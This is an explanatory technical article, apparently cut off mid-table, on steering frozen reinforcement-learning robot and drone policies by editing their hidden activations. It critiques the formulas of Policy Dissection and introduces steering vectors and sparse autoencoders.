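# Human Control of Trained Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Their Internal Representations

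## What it means to control a policy from the inside

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns each observation into an action, many times a second. Researchers use such policies to make robots walk, fly drones and drive simulated cars. Most of these policies have no controls for a person to use, but someone who wants different behaviour can retrain the network or take over by hand. A third option is to keep the trained network as it is, find the numbers inside it that govern speed, direction or height, and change them while the network runs.

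In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) made a simulated two-legged robot crouch, although it had only learned to walk forward. The robot was a model of the biped Cassie, and its policy had no crouch command and had never been rewarded for crouching. They found parts of the network whose activity varied with the height of the robot's body. Pressing a key overwrote the output of those parts while the rest of the network ran as usual, and this made the robot crouch. The same method made it jump and do backflips, and a person at a keyboard used it to steer the robot through a parkour course. The Cassie result is a demonstration, and Li and colleagues give no success rate for it.

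### What the network computes

It helps to see how little goes in and out. *FlowStride*, a paper on walking controllers, gives the figures for a Unitree G1 humanoid with 12 leg joints. Fifty times a second, according to *FlowStride* (2026), the policy receives 225 numbers, which are the five most recent readings of the body's state. It outputs 12 numbers, one target position per joint, measured from a standing pose. A much simpler controller then turns the targets into torques:

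$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q_0 + a - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

$q$ is the vector of joint angles, $q_0$ is the standing pose, $a$ is the policy's output, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. Each joint behaves like a damped spring, and the policy acts only by moving the point that the spring pulls towards.

Between input and output lie the hidden layers. A layer is a list of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

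$$h^{l} = \sigma(W^{l} h^{l-1} + b^{l}), \qquad h^{0} = o$$

A unit's activation is the number it outputs at one time step. The vector $h^l$ of these numbers for a whole layer is also called an activation. One of the driving policies that Li and colleagues studied has two hidden layers of 256 units each, so its hidden layers produce 512 activations at each time step, all between −1 and 1.

Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$ so as to maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

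$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the simulated car, the reward was distance covered along the lane, plus a little for speed, plus 10 for arriving, minus 5 for a crash or a traffic violation. Nothing in $J$ concerns the hidden units. If one of them ends up tracking the height of a robot's body, that is because tracking height helped to earn reward, or by luck. A frozen policy is one whose weights stay as training left them while somebody controls it.

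### Where a person can get in

Shared control means that a person and a policy both influence what the agent does during a task. The person's influence can enter at several places, and they are easiest to see after cutting the network in two. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, do this for a policy that flies groups of small drones. They pick a hidden layer, write $F$ for all the computation up to it and $G$ for all the computation after it:

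$$h_t = F(o_t), \qquad a_t = G(h_t)$$

| Where the person enters | What then runs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $a = G(F(o))$ | frozen |
| Retraining with a command $c$ as input | $a = G'(F'(o, c))$ | new |
| Observation | $a = G(F(\tilde o))$ | frozen |
| Activation | $a = G(\tilde h)$, where $\tilde h$ is an edited $F(o)$ | frozen |
| Action | $\tilde a$, a replacement, blend or correction of $G(F(o))$ | frozen |

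Retraining produces a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a command or goal as an extra input. The sprinting humanoid's policy in *Push the Limit* (2026), for example, receives 56 numbers about the body and 7 more that make up the command: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and a label that selects standing, turning in place, walking or running. For low obstacles, *REACH* (2026) trains one humanoid policy to walk at variable height and another to crawl, with partly different rewards, and a planner sends height commands to both. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a four-legged robot a task close to the bar problem. The underside of a beam is 0.30 m off the ground, and the reference motion for training lowers the body-height target from 0.30 m to 0.20 m, starting 0.30 m before the beam and ending 0.30 m after it.

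Anyone who knows in advance that the robot will have to crouch should probably do this. Computing time is a weak argument against it, since Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics card, and their code also produced the Cassie policy. The design work takes more effort. Li and colleagues point out that somebody has to change the observations, write a reward for each behaviour, and choose the goals and starting states with care. Das and colleagues add that a policy with new weights can lose old skills and needs to be validated again. Sometimes this isn't an option because the person has only a finished policy. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Steering* that such a policy may have no input for preferences.

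An operator can also try to control a policy by changing its observations. If the policy receives its own body height, the operator could inflate that reading in the hope that the robot lowers itself. This works only for quantities that the policy receives. The G1 policy in *FlowStride* doesn't receive its forward speed, which the hardware doesn't measure directly, so an operator can't slow the robot by misreporting its speed. Cassie's network had an input for commands, but that input was always "straight ahead" during training, so the network couldn't learn what other values meant. Policies that use camera images give an operator more to change, and *STAR* (2026) lists several methods that remove distracting material from the visual input.

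A person can also intervene at the network's output, by changing the actions directly. This is natural in a car, because the actions are steering, throttle and brake, and people can drive. On the G1, a person would have to supply 12 joint targets 50 times a second, or 600 numbers every second, and mistakes would make the robot fall. A program therefore has to translate what the person wants into joint targets.

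Activation-level control uses the frozen policy's own later layers as that program. A person sets one or a few entries of $h$, directly or by pressing a key, and the policy then "resumes its original computation" (Lee, 2026, *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*). Overwriting a unit's output with a chosen value is called stimulation.

### Why balance might survive the change

If the person overwrites one unit in a layer of 256, the other 255 still carry information from the real sensors, and $G$ combines all 256 into coordinated joint targets. One time step later, $F$ receives the robot's actual posture, including any effect of the stimulation, and the policy keeps correcting for a lean or a stumble. So the robot might crouch and stay on its feet, although nobody trained it to do both at once.

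A little algebra shows how much this argument can bear. If the unit's activation moves from $h_i$ to a nearby value $v$, then

$$G(\tilde h) \approx G(h) + (v - h_i)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}.$$

To a first approximation, stimulating a unit adds a correction to the policy's own action. The trained weights determine how the correction spreads across the joints. The spread changes with the robot's state because the derivative of the action with respect to the unit's activation changes too. This advantage mostly disappears in the last hidden layer. If the output layer is linear, as it commonly is, the derivative is a fixed column of weights, so stimulation always adds the same pattern of joint offsets, varying only in size. Overwriting the unit's activation also removes whatever the unit was contributing. If the unit was helping to keep the robot upright, the robot loses that help while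 the key is down.

That balance survives is therefore a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it in the general case. Training tuned $G$ only on activations that $F$ produced, and those may occupy a small part of the available space. Lee collected about 27,000 activation vectors from a robot-arm policy and found that 29 directions out of 512 accounted for 90 percent of their variance. An edit in an arbitrary direction can easily hand $G$ an input unlike anything it met in training. (Lee's policy learned by imitating demonstrations, so the exact figure need not hold for a walker trained by reinforcement.)

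*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that produce robot-arm motions by gradually refining random noise. It derives that steering inside the network only shifts probability among motions such a policy could already produce. The result doesn't apply to a walker that outputs a single action for each observation, because that policy has no alternatives to reweight. If steering changes the walker's action, the new action is one it would not otherwise have taken in that state.

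Keeping the layers after an edit frozen does not guarantee that a policy will still avoid collisions. Das and colleagues steered drones into formation by editing one layer of a frozen navigation policy. When a learned editor could change only a few selected features of that layer, 98.5 percent of episodes were collision-free, compared with 99.5 percent for the unedited policy. When the editor could freely change all 30 numbers in the layer, the figure fell to 66.6 percent, even though both edits passed through the same frozen layers.

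Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with a four-legged robot, which some participants struggled to control on bumpy ground. If the robot is pitching forward down a small slope, a badly timed stop command can make it roll or flip over. To limit the forward flip when stopping, the researchers also stimulated a second unit, one related to pitch. They would not have needed to if the later layers had fully compensated for the disturbance.

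### The precedent in the motor cortex

Physiologists tried controlling animals from the inside long before anyone tried it on software. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig evoked muscle twitches by passing brief electrical pulses into the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. Three years later David Ferrier produced apparently purposeful movements with longer stimulation. Most later experiments used pulse trains shorter than 50 milliseconds and produced twitches. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) stimulated two monkeys for 500 milliseconds, roughly the time a monkey takes to reach for something.

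Stimulating one site made the monkey's hand close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, which opened. Stimulating others made an arm move as if to ward off a blow. At 279 of the 324 sites tested (86 percent), stimulation moved some part of the body to the same final posture wherever it had started. The sites formed a rough map of the hand's final positions across the cortex, which Graziano and colleagues called a stimulation-evoked map. This work inspired Li and colleagues, who use the term for a list of which units to stimulate for which behaviour.

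Graziano and colleagues made one measurement that bears directly on the hypothesis about later layers. When they held a monkey's arm straight and stimulated one site, they recorded a burst of activity in the biceps, which bends the elbow. When they held the arm bent, stimulating the same site produced a burst in the triceps, which straightens it. The signal was the same both times, but the circuits between cortex and muscle turned it into opposite commands depending on the arm's position. A policy's later layers would have to do something comparable to keep a crouching robot upright. Coordination was limited in the monkeys too. When the experimenters put an obstacle in the hand's path, the hand ran into it and stayed pressed against it until the current stopped.

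Capaday (2022) disputes this reading of the movements in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*. In anaesthetised cats, 50-millisecond and 500-millisecond trains activated the same muscles, and Capaday argues that stimulation evokes a pattern of muscle activity rather than a controlled path through space. Such a pattern, held steady, can bring a limb to rest in the same place from many starting points without planning. The biceps and triceps result is hard to explain by a fixed pattern, but it comes from a single site in a different species. The dispute matters for robots because their joints also act like springs. A constant offset to the G1's 12 joint targets would draw its legs towards one posture from any start, without any coordination by the policy. A reliable crouch is therefore not enough to show that the policy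 is coordinating the movement. Staying upright on uneven ground while crouching would be better evidence.

The analogy is limited because brain stimulation is less precise than intervening on an artificial network. Current from an electrode spreads to neurons connected with those at its tip, and Graziano and colleagues call their own stimulation nonphysiological and urge caution. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every unit at every time step and set any one of them to an exact value without directly changing its neighbours. In simulation, the experimenter can also rerun the same episode from the same start, with and without the change, which is impossible with a monkey.

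The monkey is easier in one respect, because neighbouring sites in its cortex tend to produce related postures, so each result gives a hint about where to put the electrode next. The units in a policy's hidden layer have no such order. If the units are shuffled and their weights are rearranged to match, the network computes exactly the same actions. Knowing what unit 37 does therefore gives no clue about unit 38, and finding the unit that lowers the body requires searching the recordings.

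## Matching single units to movements by frequency

Li and colleagues search the recordings by comparing frequencies. A walking robot's body bobs, sways and twists with every step, and the activations inside its policy rise and fall too. To make the robot turn, they look for the unit whose activation has the frequency closest to that of the yaw rate (how fast the body rotates about its vertical axis). They hypothesize that stimulating this unit will change the yaw rate. They call it the motor primitive for yaw rate, borrowing the term "motor primitive" from research on biological movement.

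Li, Peng and colleagues described the procedure twice, in the conference paper and in a version with a slightly longer title, *Human-AI Shared Control via Frequency-based Policy Dissection* (2022). Both versions print the same matching formulas. As printed, these have faults that could lead the search to the wrong unit, so they are worth testing on small numbers.

### Recording the policy

The first step is to run the frozen policy for five episodes, each a complete run from start to finish, and log two sets of time series. One set holds the output of every hidden unit at every time step. That makes 512 series for the driving policy and 1,024 for the policy of the four-legged A1 robot, which has four hidden layers of 256 units. The other set holds the kinematic attributes. For Cassie, according to metadriverse's *Policy Dissection*, the released code, the useful ones were yaw rate, forward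 speed, height and torque. (Torque is a turning force and not a motion, but the procedure treats it the same way.)

A person has to choose the attributes, which can be any quantities the simulator computes, not only the policy's inputs. On a physical robot, the choice would be limited to what the sensors measure. The recordings also contain only what the robot did in those five episodes. Cassie only walked straight ahead, so all the evidence about turning has to come from small twists of its body.

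### Comparing spectrograms

The next step breaks each series into frequencies. For a series $x$, which can be a unit's output or an attribute, Li and colleagues compute the short-time Fourier transform:

$$\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x)=\sum_t x_t\,w(t-d)\,e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega t}$$

Here $w$ is a window that keeps 64 time steps around step $d$ and discards the rest. The factor $e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega t}$ is a wave of frequency $\omega$. Multiplying the windowed series by this wave and summing over time gives a complex number. Its size measures how strongly the series oscillates at that frequency inside the window, and its angle, the phase, gives the oscillation's position in its cycle. The window then moves forward by 16 steps and the calculation repeats, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data.

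Li and colleagues use a Blackman window, a bell-shaped set of weights that falls to zero at both ends, because cutting a series off abruptly would smear its power over frequencies it doesn't contain. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, like the G1's, each window lasts 1.28 seconds and the frequencies are 0.78 Hz apart. That is coarse for walking, since rhythms of 1.5 and 2 Hz would largely blur together. One transform of the whole episode would separate them better, but it wouldn't show when each rhythm occurred. Li and colleagues want that timing because a good match should speed up and slow down with the attribute.

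Squaring the size of the transform gives the spectrogram:

$$\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid x)=\left|\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x)\right|^2$$

This is a grid of powers, with one column for each window and one row for each frequency. An episode of 1,500 steps gives 90 columns and 33 rows. The grid does not include phase, so a unit that peaks shortly before the body turns can match as well as one that peaks at the same moment.

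The distance between a unit $z$ and an attribute $s$ is the sum of the differences between their grids, cell by cell:

$$\mathrm{Dis}(z,s)=\sum_d\sum_\omega \big\|\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid z)-\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s)\big\|_2$$

Each cell holds a single number, so the norm is just the absolute value of the difference. The motor primitive $m$ for an attribute is the unit with the smallest distance, averaged over the $N=5$ episodes:

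$$m=\underset{z}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Dis}(z_n,s_n)$$

For the driving policy, the search identified two units, both in the first of the two hidden layers. A student project for the UCLA RL Course (2022) reprints the control map from the released code, in which unit 1 changes lanes and unit 249 brakes.

The formula always returns the unit that matches most closely, even if no unit is related to the robot's height. The procedure has no threshold for rejecting a poor match.

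### Finding the sign

The person also needs to know which way to push the unit. In the simulated four-legged Ant, for example, a positive value for one unit moves the robot left and a negative value moves it right. The spectrograms can't supply the sign because they contain no phase, so Li and colleagues go back to the transforms. They pick one frequency, $\omega^*$, which they call the predominant one. At that frequency they subtract the attribute's phase from the unit's phase in every window, and average over all $D$ windows and $N$ episodes:

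$$p=\frac{1}{DN}\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^* \mid m_n)\big)-\Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^* \mid s_n)\big)\Big]$$

$\Phi$ stands for taking the angle of a complex number. They then convert the average phase difference into a coefficient:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{|2p|}{\pi}$$

| Phase difference $p$ | Timing of the two series | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | they peak together | 1 |
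| $\pi/4$ | an eighth of a cycle apart | 0.5 |
| $\pi/2$ | a quarter of a cycle apart | 0 |
| $\pi$ | one peaks when the other is lowest | −1 |

If $\rho$ is positive, positive stimulation should increase the attribute, and if $\rho$ is negative, it should reduce it. To set the strength of stimulation, one version of the paper multiplies a hand-picked constant by $\rho$, while the other divides the constant by $\rho$. When $\rho$ is near zero, the first formula gives almost no stimulation and the second gives very strong stimulation.

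### Loud and quiet series

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so halving a signal's amplitude cuts its power to a quarter. Two series with the same rhythm can therefore be far apart because one has a smaller amplitude. This becomes a practical problem when the attributes are measured in different units.

In this example, a robot's yaw rate swings by 0.1 radians per second (5.73 degrees per second) either way. The table compares the yaw rate with four invented network units, taking power as squared amplitude and ignoring everything else a real spectrogram would contain.

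| Unit | Size of swing | Rhythm | Distance, yaw rate in degrees per second | Distance, yaw rate in radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | same as yaw rate | **32.19** | 0.63 |
| B | 0.8 | different | 33.47 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | same as yaw rate | 32.67 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | silent | 32.83 | **0.01** |

For the same robot and policy, the search picks unit A when it uses degrees, which is a sensible choice. When it uses radians, it picks unit D, which never does anything.

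A little algebra shows why. For any two powers, $|a-b| = a+b-2\min(a,b)$. Adding this up over the grid gives

$$\mathrm{Dis}(z,s)=P_s+P_z-2\,O(z,s),$$

where $P_s$ and $P_z$ are the total powers of the attribute and the unit, and $O$ is the power that their spectrograms have in common. $P_s$ is the same for every unit, so only $P_z-2O$ affects the choice. A silent unit scores zero on this. An active unit beats it only if more than half of the unit's power overlaps with the attribute's spectrogram. If the attribute is very quiet, almost no active unit can manage that. If it is very loud, the search favours the loudest unit with roughly the right rhythm.

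A signal's constant level also affects the match. If a robot walks at 1 metre per second and its speed oscillates by 0.1 either way, the peak power of the constant part is 400 times that of the oscillation. The Blackman window spreads the constant part over the three lowest frequencies, which reach 1.56 Hz at 50 steps a second, and a walking rhythm may well lie in that range. The unit matched to forward speed could then be one whose average output is about the right size, whatever its rhythm.

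Both problems go away if the experimenter subtracts the mean from each series and divides by its standard deviation before the transform. The formulas don't include this step, although the code may. The code's documentation points to two worked dissections, one of the four-legged ANYmal robot and one of the driving policy, and to a notebook for reading the results, but it doesn't cover rescaling or the handling of phases. Anyone who reuses metadriverse's code should check the source files for both before relying on a match.

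In a steady walk, nearly everything in the body oscillates at the stride frequency or a multiple of it, and so do many of the units. Even after rescaling, frequency therefore does little to distinguish a unit that governs height from one that governs pitch. The experimenter can easily check for this problem by pairing a unit's recording from one episode with the attribute's recording from another. If the distance hardly rises, the match reflects the general rhythm of the gait and is weak evidence of a link between that unit and that attribute.

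Das and colleagues avoided the scale problem in their drone work by using correlation. Their candidates were features computed from a layer's activations, not single units, but the same score would work for units. They divide the recorded flights into several splits and compute the Pearson correlation $r$ between each candidate and a measure of the behaviour in every split. Then they subtract the spread from the average:

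$$S=\operatorname{mean}|r|-\operatorname{std}|r|$$

A candidate with correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.6. One with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same average but scores only 0.18, because its relation to the behaviour disappears in part of the data. Correlation doesn't change when the units change from radians to degrees, but it is sensitive to timing. Two identical waves a quarter of a cycle apart have a correlation of zero. The spectrogram distance tolerates that delay but not a change of scale.

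Signal processing has a standard measure that tolerates both, called coherence. It checks whether two series keep a constant phase difference and a constant ratio of amplitudes from window to window:

$$C(\omega)=\frac{\big|\sum_d Z_d\,\overline{S_d}\big|^2}{\sum_d |Z_d|^2\;\sum_d |S_d|^2}$$

$Z_d$ and $S_d$ are the two transforms at frequency $\omega$ in window $d$, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the relation is perfectly steady and falls towards 0 as it becomes erratic. In a regular gait many units would still score high, for the reason just given. But with coherence, the choice between radians and degrees would never cause a silent unit to be selected over an active one.

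### Errors in the timing

One problem with the sign formula is that it averages phase differences as ordinary numbers, even though $+\pi$ and $-\pi$ are the same position in the cycle. If a unit always moves opposite to its attribute, with a little noise, half of the windows might give a difference of $+0.95\pi$ and the other half $-0.95\pi$. The average is 0, so $\rho$ comes out as 1 when it should be close to −1, and a person who trusted it would push the unit the wrong way. A unit that leads by a quarter cycle in half of the windows and lags by a quarter cycle in the rest also gets $\rho=1$, although each window on its own would give 0.

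Subtracting raw angles can even take $\rho$ out of its range. Phases of $0.9\pi$ and $-0.9\pi$ are $0.2\pi$ apart, but subtracting them gives $1.8\pi$ and therefore $\rho=-2.6$. The usual remedy is to represent each phase difference as a unit vector, add the vectors, and take the direction of the sum.

The choice of $\omega^*$ is also odd. Li and colleagues describe it as the predominant frequency, but both versions of the paper define it as

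$$\omega^*=\underset{\omega}{\arg\max}\sum_d\big\|\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid m)-\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s)\big\|_2,$$

which is the frequency at which the two spectrograms differ most. Suppose a unit and an attribute both have a power of 1 at 2 Hz, and the unit also has a slight tremor of power 0.1 at 6 Hz. The difference at 2 Hz is zero, so the formula selects 6 Hz, where the attribute has no oscillation and its phase is noise. The better the match, the worse this gets. In practice the damage may be small. If one series is much louder than the other, the largest difference falls at the louder one's main frequency, which is probably the right place to look.

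A deeper problem concerns which series to record. In the conference paper, Li and colleagues model stimulation as acting on an attribute's rate of change, so that activating a speed unit amounts to applying an acceleration. But a rate of change leads the quantity itself by a quarter of a cycle:

$$s=\sin\omega t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot s=\omega\cos\omega t=\omega\sin\!\left(\omega t+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

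A unit that drives the attribute exactly as described would therefore have $p=\pi/2$ and $\rho=0$, so the formula would give it no sign. If the recorded series is instead the change in the attribute, the same unit has $\rho=1$.

The conference paper is ambiguous about whether the matching uses the kinematic attributes themselves or their changes. In the recording step, $s$ is the measured attribute, such as velocity, but in the matching step, the transform is applied to the "change of kinematic attributes". The choice affects the matching because taking differences removes constant levels and strengthens fast oscillations relative to slow ones. For the A1 robot, Li and colleagues mention units related to yaw and units related to yaw rate, which is the rate of change of yaw. A unit perfectly in step with the yaw rate would get $\rho=1$ for yaw rate and $\rho=0$ for yaw.

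Ordinary delays have a similar effect. If the body responds a tenth of a second after the unit and the rhythm is 2 Hz, the delay is a fifth of a cycle, so $p=0.4\pi$ and $\rho=0.2$ even if the unit completely controls the movement.

The method is still useful because a person can check the sign by trying a positive value, then a negative one, and watching the robot. Li and colleagues already choose the strength of stimulation by trying out values, so they would notice a reversed sign. A bad match is harder to notice. If the search returns the wrong unit and stimulating it does nothing, a person would naturally conclude that the policy has no motor primitive for that attribute, even though there may be a good one elsewhere in the layer.

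### Units that sense and units that drive

Even with every formula corrected, a unit whose rhythm matches a movement may help cause that movement or may only reflect it. Policies receive measurements of their own motion, and a unit that simply passes one of these measurements on will match the movement very well.

When a unit is stimulated, the difference can make the effect the opposite of the one predicted. For example, a unit's activation might encode how far a robot has turned from its course, and later layers might use that activation to turn the robot back. In the recordings, the activation and the heading rise and fall together, so $\rho=1$ and the formula predicts that raising the activation will increase the turn. But raising it would make the later layers respond as if the robot had turned too far, and they would steer it the other way.

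The driving policy shows that the worry is realistic. Its inputs include the car's speed and its distances to the left and right boundaries, and the two units in the control map are in the first hidden layer, where each unit's value depends directly on a weighted sum of the inputs. Stimulating the lane-change unit may therefore work much like giving the policy a false distance. The evidence on braking is more favourable to Li and colleagues. They brake the car by giving a negative value to a unit that is positively related to speed, so the unit's effect has the sign that the formula predicts. If later layers had used that unit to hold the car at a steady speed, a negative value would have made the car accelerate.

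A unit can also look irrelevant in the recordings but turn out to be important. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an expert player of the video game Pong with only three active units in one of its layers. The paper gives each unit's Fisher ratio, which measures how well the unit's output distinguishes between moving up, moving down and staying put. Two of the units had ratios of 0.724 and 0.801. The third, unit 54, had a ratio of 0.014, so its output provided almost no information about the player's choice of action. Yet removing it cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

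The paper's explanation is that unit 54 encodes value, the player's estimate of its future reward. The unit's correlation with value was 0.516, and the same layer fed both the value estimate and the choice of action. This explanation seems incomplete, because a player of this kind uses the value estimate in training, not to choose moves. If the experimenters removed the unit after training, the loss of points must have come through the choice of action, perhaps because unit 54 changes how the outputs of the other two combine. A search that scores units one at a time would miss that kind of interaction.

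### What happened during training

Li and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the matches are not accidental. They trained a driving policy on 50 simulated roads with light traffic, applied Policy Dissection to the finished policy, and found one unit that matched speed and another that matched the distance to the side of the road. They then traced how closely each unit had matched its attribute throughout training.

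The distance for the speed unit fell as the policy improved. It fell fastest between epochs 20 and 30 (an epoch is one round of training), when the success rate, the share of episodes in which the car arrived, also rose rapidly. The distance for the other unit fell along with the rate at which cars drove off the road. Li and colleagues conclude that important motor primitives emerge during training and that the units gradually specialise.

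The timing is suggestive, but the evidence is correlational. Training changes almost everything about a policy, and any quantity that settles between epochs 20 and 30 would follow the success rate equally well. Li and colleagues also chose these two units because their distances were the smallest at the end of training, and a unit chosen for a low final value will tend to show a falling curve even if it has no special role. The obvious control would be to plot the same curves for units that the search didn't choose.

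A half-trained policy presumably drives erratically and a good one smoothly, so the spectrogram of the car's speed changes too. The distance between unit and attribute can therefore shrink without any change in the unit's activity. Episode length also affects the distance, because the distance is a sum over windows and a longer episode contains more of them.

The plots also hide the size of the effect. Li and colleagues rescaled each curve so that its highest point is 1 and its lowest is 0:

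$$\tilde d=\frac{d-\min(d)}{\max(d)-\min(d)}$$

A distance that fell from 100 to 98 would span the same range on the plot as one that fell from 100 to 5. This rescaling comes after the matching, so it doesn't correct the matching for differences in amplitude between series either.

Li and colleagues present the training curves as a check on correlation and base their case for causation on what happened when people stimulated the units.

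### What the method assumes

The procedure assumes a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Li and colleagues also dissected driving policies with six hidden layers and with a different activation function. All of their tests used continuous actions and a list of measurements as input. They leave image-processing networks and discrete actions, such as the three moves in Pong, to later work.

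A stronger assumption is that each motor skill has its own dominant frequency. Li and colleagues cite *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), a study of the networks that control a simulated rat, for this idea. Running and walking fit it well, but a lane change doesn't because it happens only once. A lane change appears in the spectrogram as a brief rise in power at the lowest frequencies, and other slow changes at the same moment would look much the same. Li and colleagues still found usable units in the driving policy, so either the timing of the changes was informative enough or the match depended partly on amplitude.

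To find a unit that controls crouching, the search looks for one that matches the rhythm of Cassie's body bobbing up and down with each step. But a crouch is a lasting drop in height, and a unit could follow the bobbing closely without influencing average height. Stimulation did make Cassie crouch under that policy, but the frequency match did not guarantee this.

Li and colleagues also assume that each attribute has one unit that drives it. The rodent study gives some reason to doubt this, since its experimenters intervened on groups of units. In one example, switching off units in the policy's final layer prevented the rodent from performing a spinning jump. In another, activating units in a different layer produced an extra spin. Switching off units in the network's separate core impaired the task less than switching off units in the policy layers. The matching formula does not account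 for these differences between layers, because it ranks all units in a single list.

Control of one attribute can be split between units. In the racing policy from *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), two first-layer units correlate with steering at +0.942 and −0.774. The first specialises in left turns and the second in right turns, and each correlates with a different unit in the second layer. A search for the single best match would return only one of the two, and a driver who stimulated it might turn well to one side and poorly to the other.

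## Finding directions and features when no single unit will do

A driver could steer the racing policy better by changing both units together, raising one while lowering the other. That amounts to adding a multiple of $(1,-1)$ to the two activations. The same idea works for a whole layer. A person picks a list of numbers $v$, one per unit, and a strength $\alpha$, and adds their product to the activations at every time step:

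$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Researchers call $v$ a steering vector. Shifting one unit is the special case in which $v$ has a single non-zero entry. For a layer of 256 units, $v$ has 256 entries, far too many to choose by trial and error, so the vector has to be derived from data.

### Why meanings and units don't line up

Suppose a layer has two units, and both depend on a robot's speed $s$ and body height $z$:

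$$h = s\,(0.8,\;0.6) + z\,(-0.6,\;0.8)$$

Raising the first unit by 1 has the same effect on the layer as raising speed by 0.8 and lowering height by 0.6. Neither unit controls speed without also affecting height, but adding $(0.8, 0.6)$ to the layer has the same effect as raising speed by 1 and leaving height unchanged.

A network can also represent more quantities than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Three quantities can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A push of size 1 along one direction then shifts the readings along the other two by −0.5 each. This interference does little harm if the quantities rarely matter at the same time.

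Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute the lack of clear meanings in single units to superposition. They measured the problem in vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They listed concepts, such as "the gripper closes next", and looked for units that were active almost only when a concept was true. A match had to be right at least 90 percent of the time, both in the recordings used for the search and in new episodes. In OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, no single unit met this standard for any concept.

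Single units did better in the part of another model, LingBot-VLA, that generates the arm's motion. They matched 29 of 74 concepts in a pot-lifting task, against 37 to 39 for learned features. How far single units fall short therefore depends on the network and the layer. Superposition is probably milder in a walking policy, which has far fewer things to represent than a model that handles images and language. That would fit with Li and colleagues' success in controlling Cassie through single units.

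### Contrast vectors

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to record the policy behaving in the wanted way and in some unwanted way, then subtract the averages:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wanted}}(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unwanted}}(h)$$

To make a robot walk faster, a person could sort its recorded steps into fast and slow ones, average the policy's activations in each group, and add the difference between the averages to the activations while the robot walks. This requires no gradients or further training.

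The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups. If the robot walked fast mainly on flat ground, the vector will partly represent flat ground as well as speed, and adding it on a slope could be dangerous. The remedy is to match the groups on everything except the behaviour, as researchers did when they compared a maze-solving policy's activations with and without the goal object in the same maze.

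### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for useful directions before anyone says what behaviour they want. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a list of features $\ell$, and then rebuilds the activations from the list:

$$\ell = E(h), \qquad \hat h = W_D\,\ell + b_D$$

Das and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of the frozen drone policy, with the standard loss:

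$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\ell\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero at any given moment. If each feature tracks one quantity, a few features can describe each moment, so both terms stay small. Column $j$ of $W_D$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the layer and can serve as a steering vector.

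Halving every feature and doubling every column of $W_D$ halves the penalty without changing $\hat h$, so the loss can be lowered just by rescaling. Ahmed and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each feature by the length of its column before summing them in the penalty. For OpenVLA, they turned a layer of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Two autoencoders trained from different random initialisations shared 81 to 83 percent of the features that matched a concept, so most of these features don't depend on the initialisation.

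The features are unlabelled, so someone still has to find the ones that matter for a given behaviour. Das and colleagues use the score from the previous section, which is the average size of the correlation across several splits of the data minus its spread. They correlate the features with the drones' velocity for speed, and with how close each group is to a square for flying in formation. They had no direct measure for avoiding surveillance cameras, because the policy had never been exposed to cameras, so they used sideways motion, velocity and clearance from obstacles as substitutes.

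The score has a weakness that shows up with two invented features:

| Feature | Correlation with speed in three splits | Average size | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.65, −0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | **0.65** |

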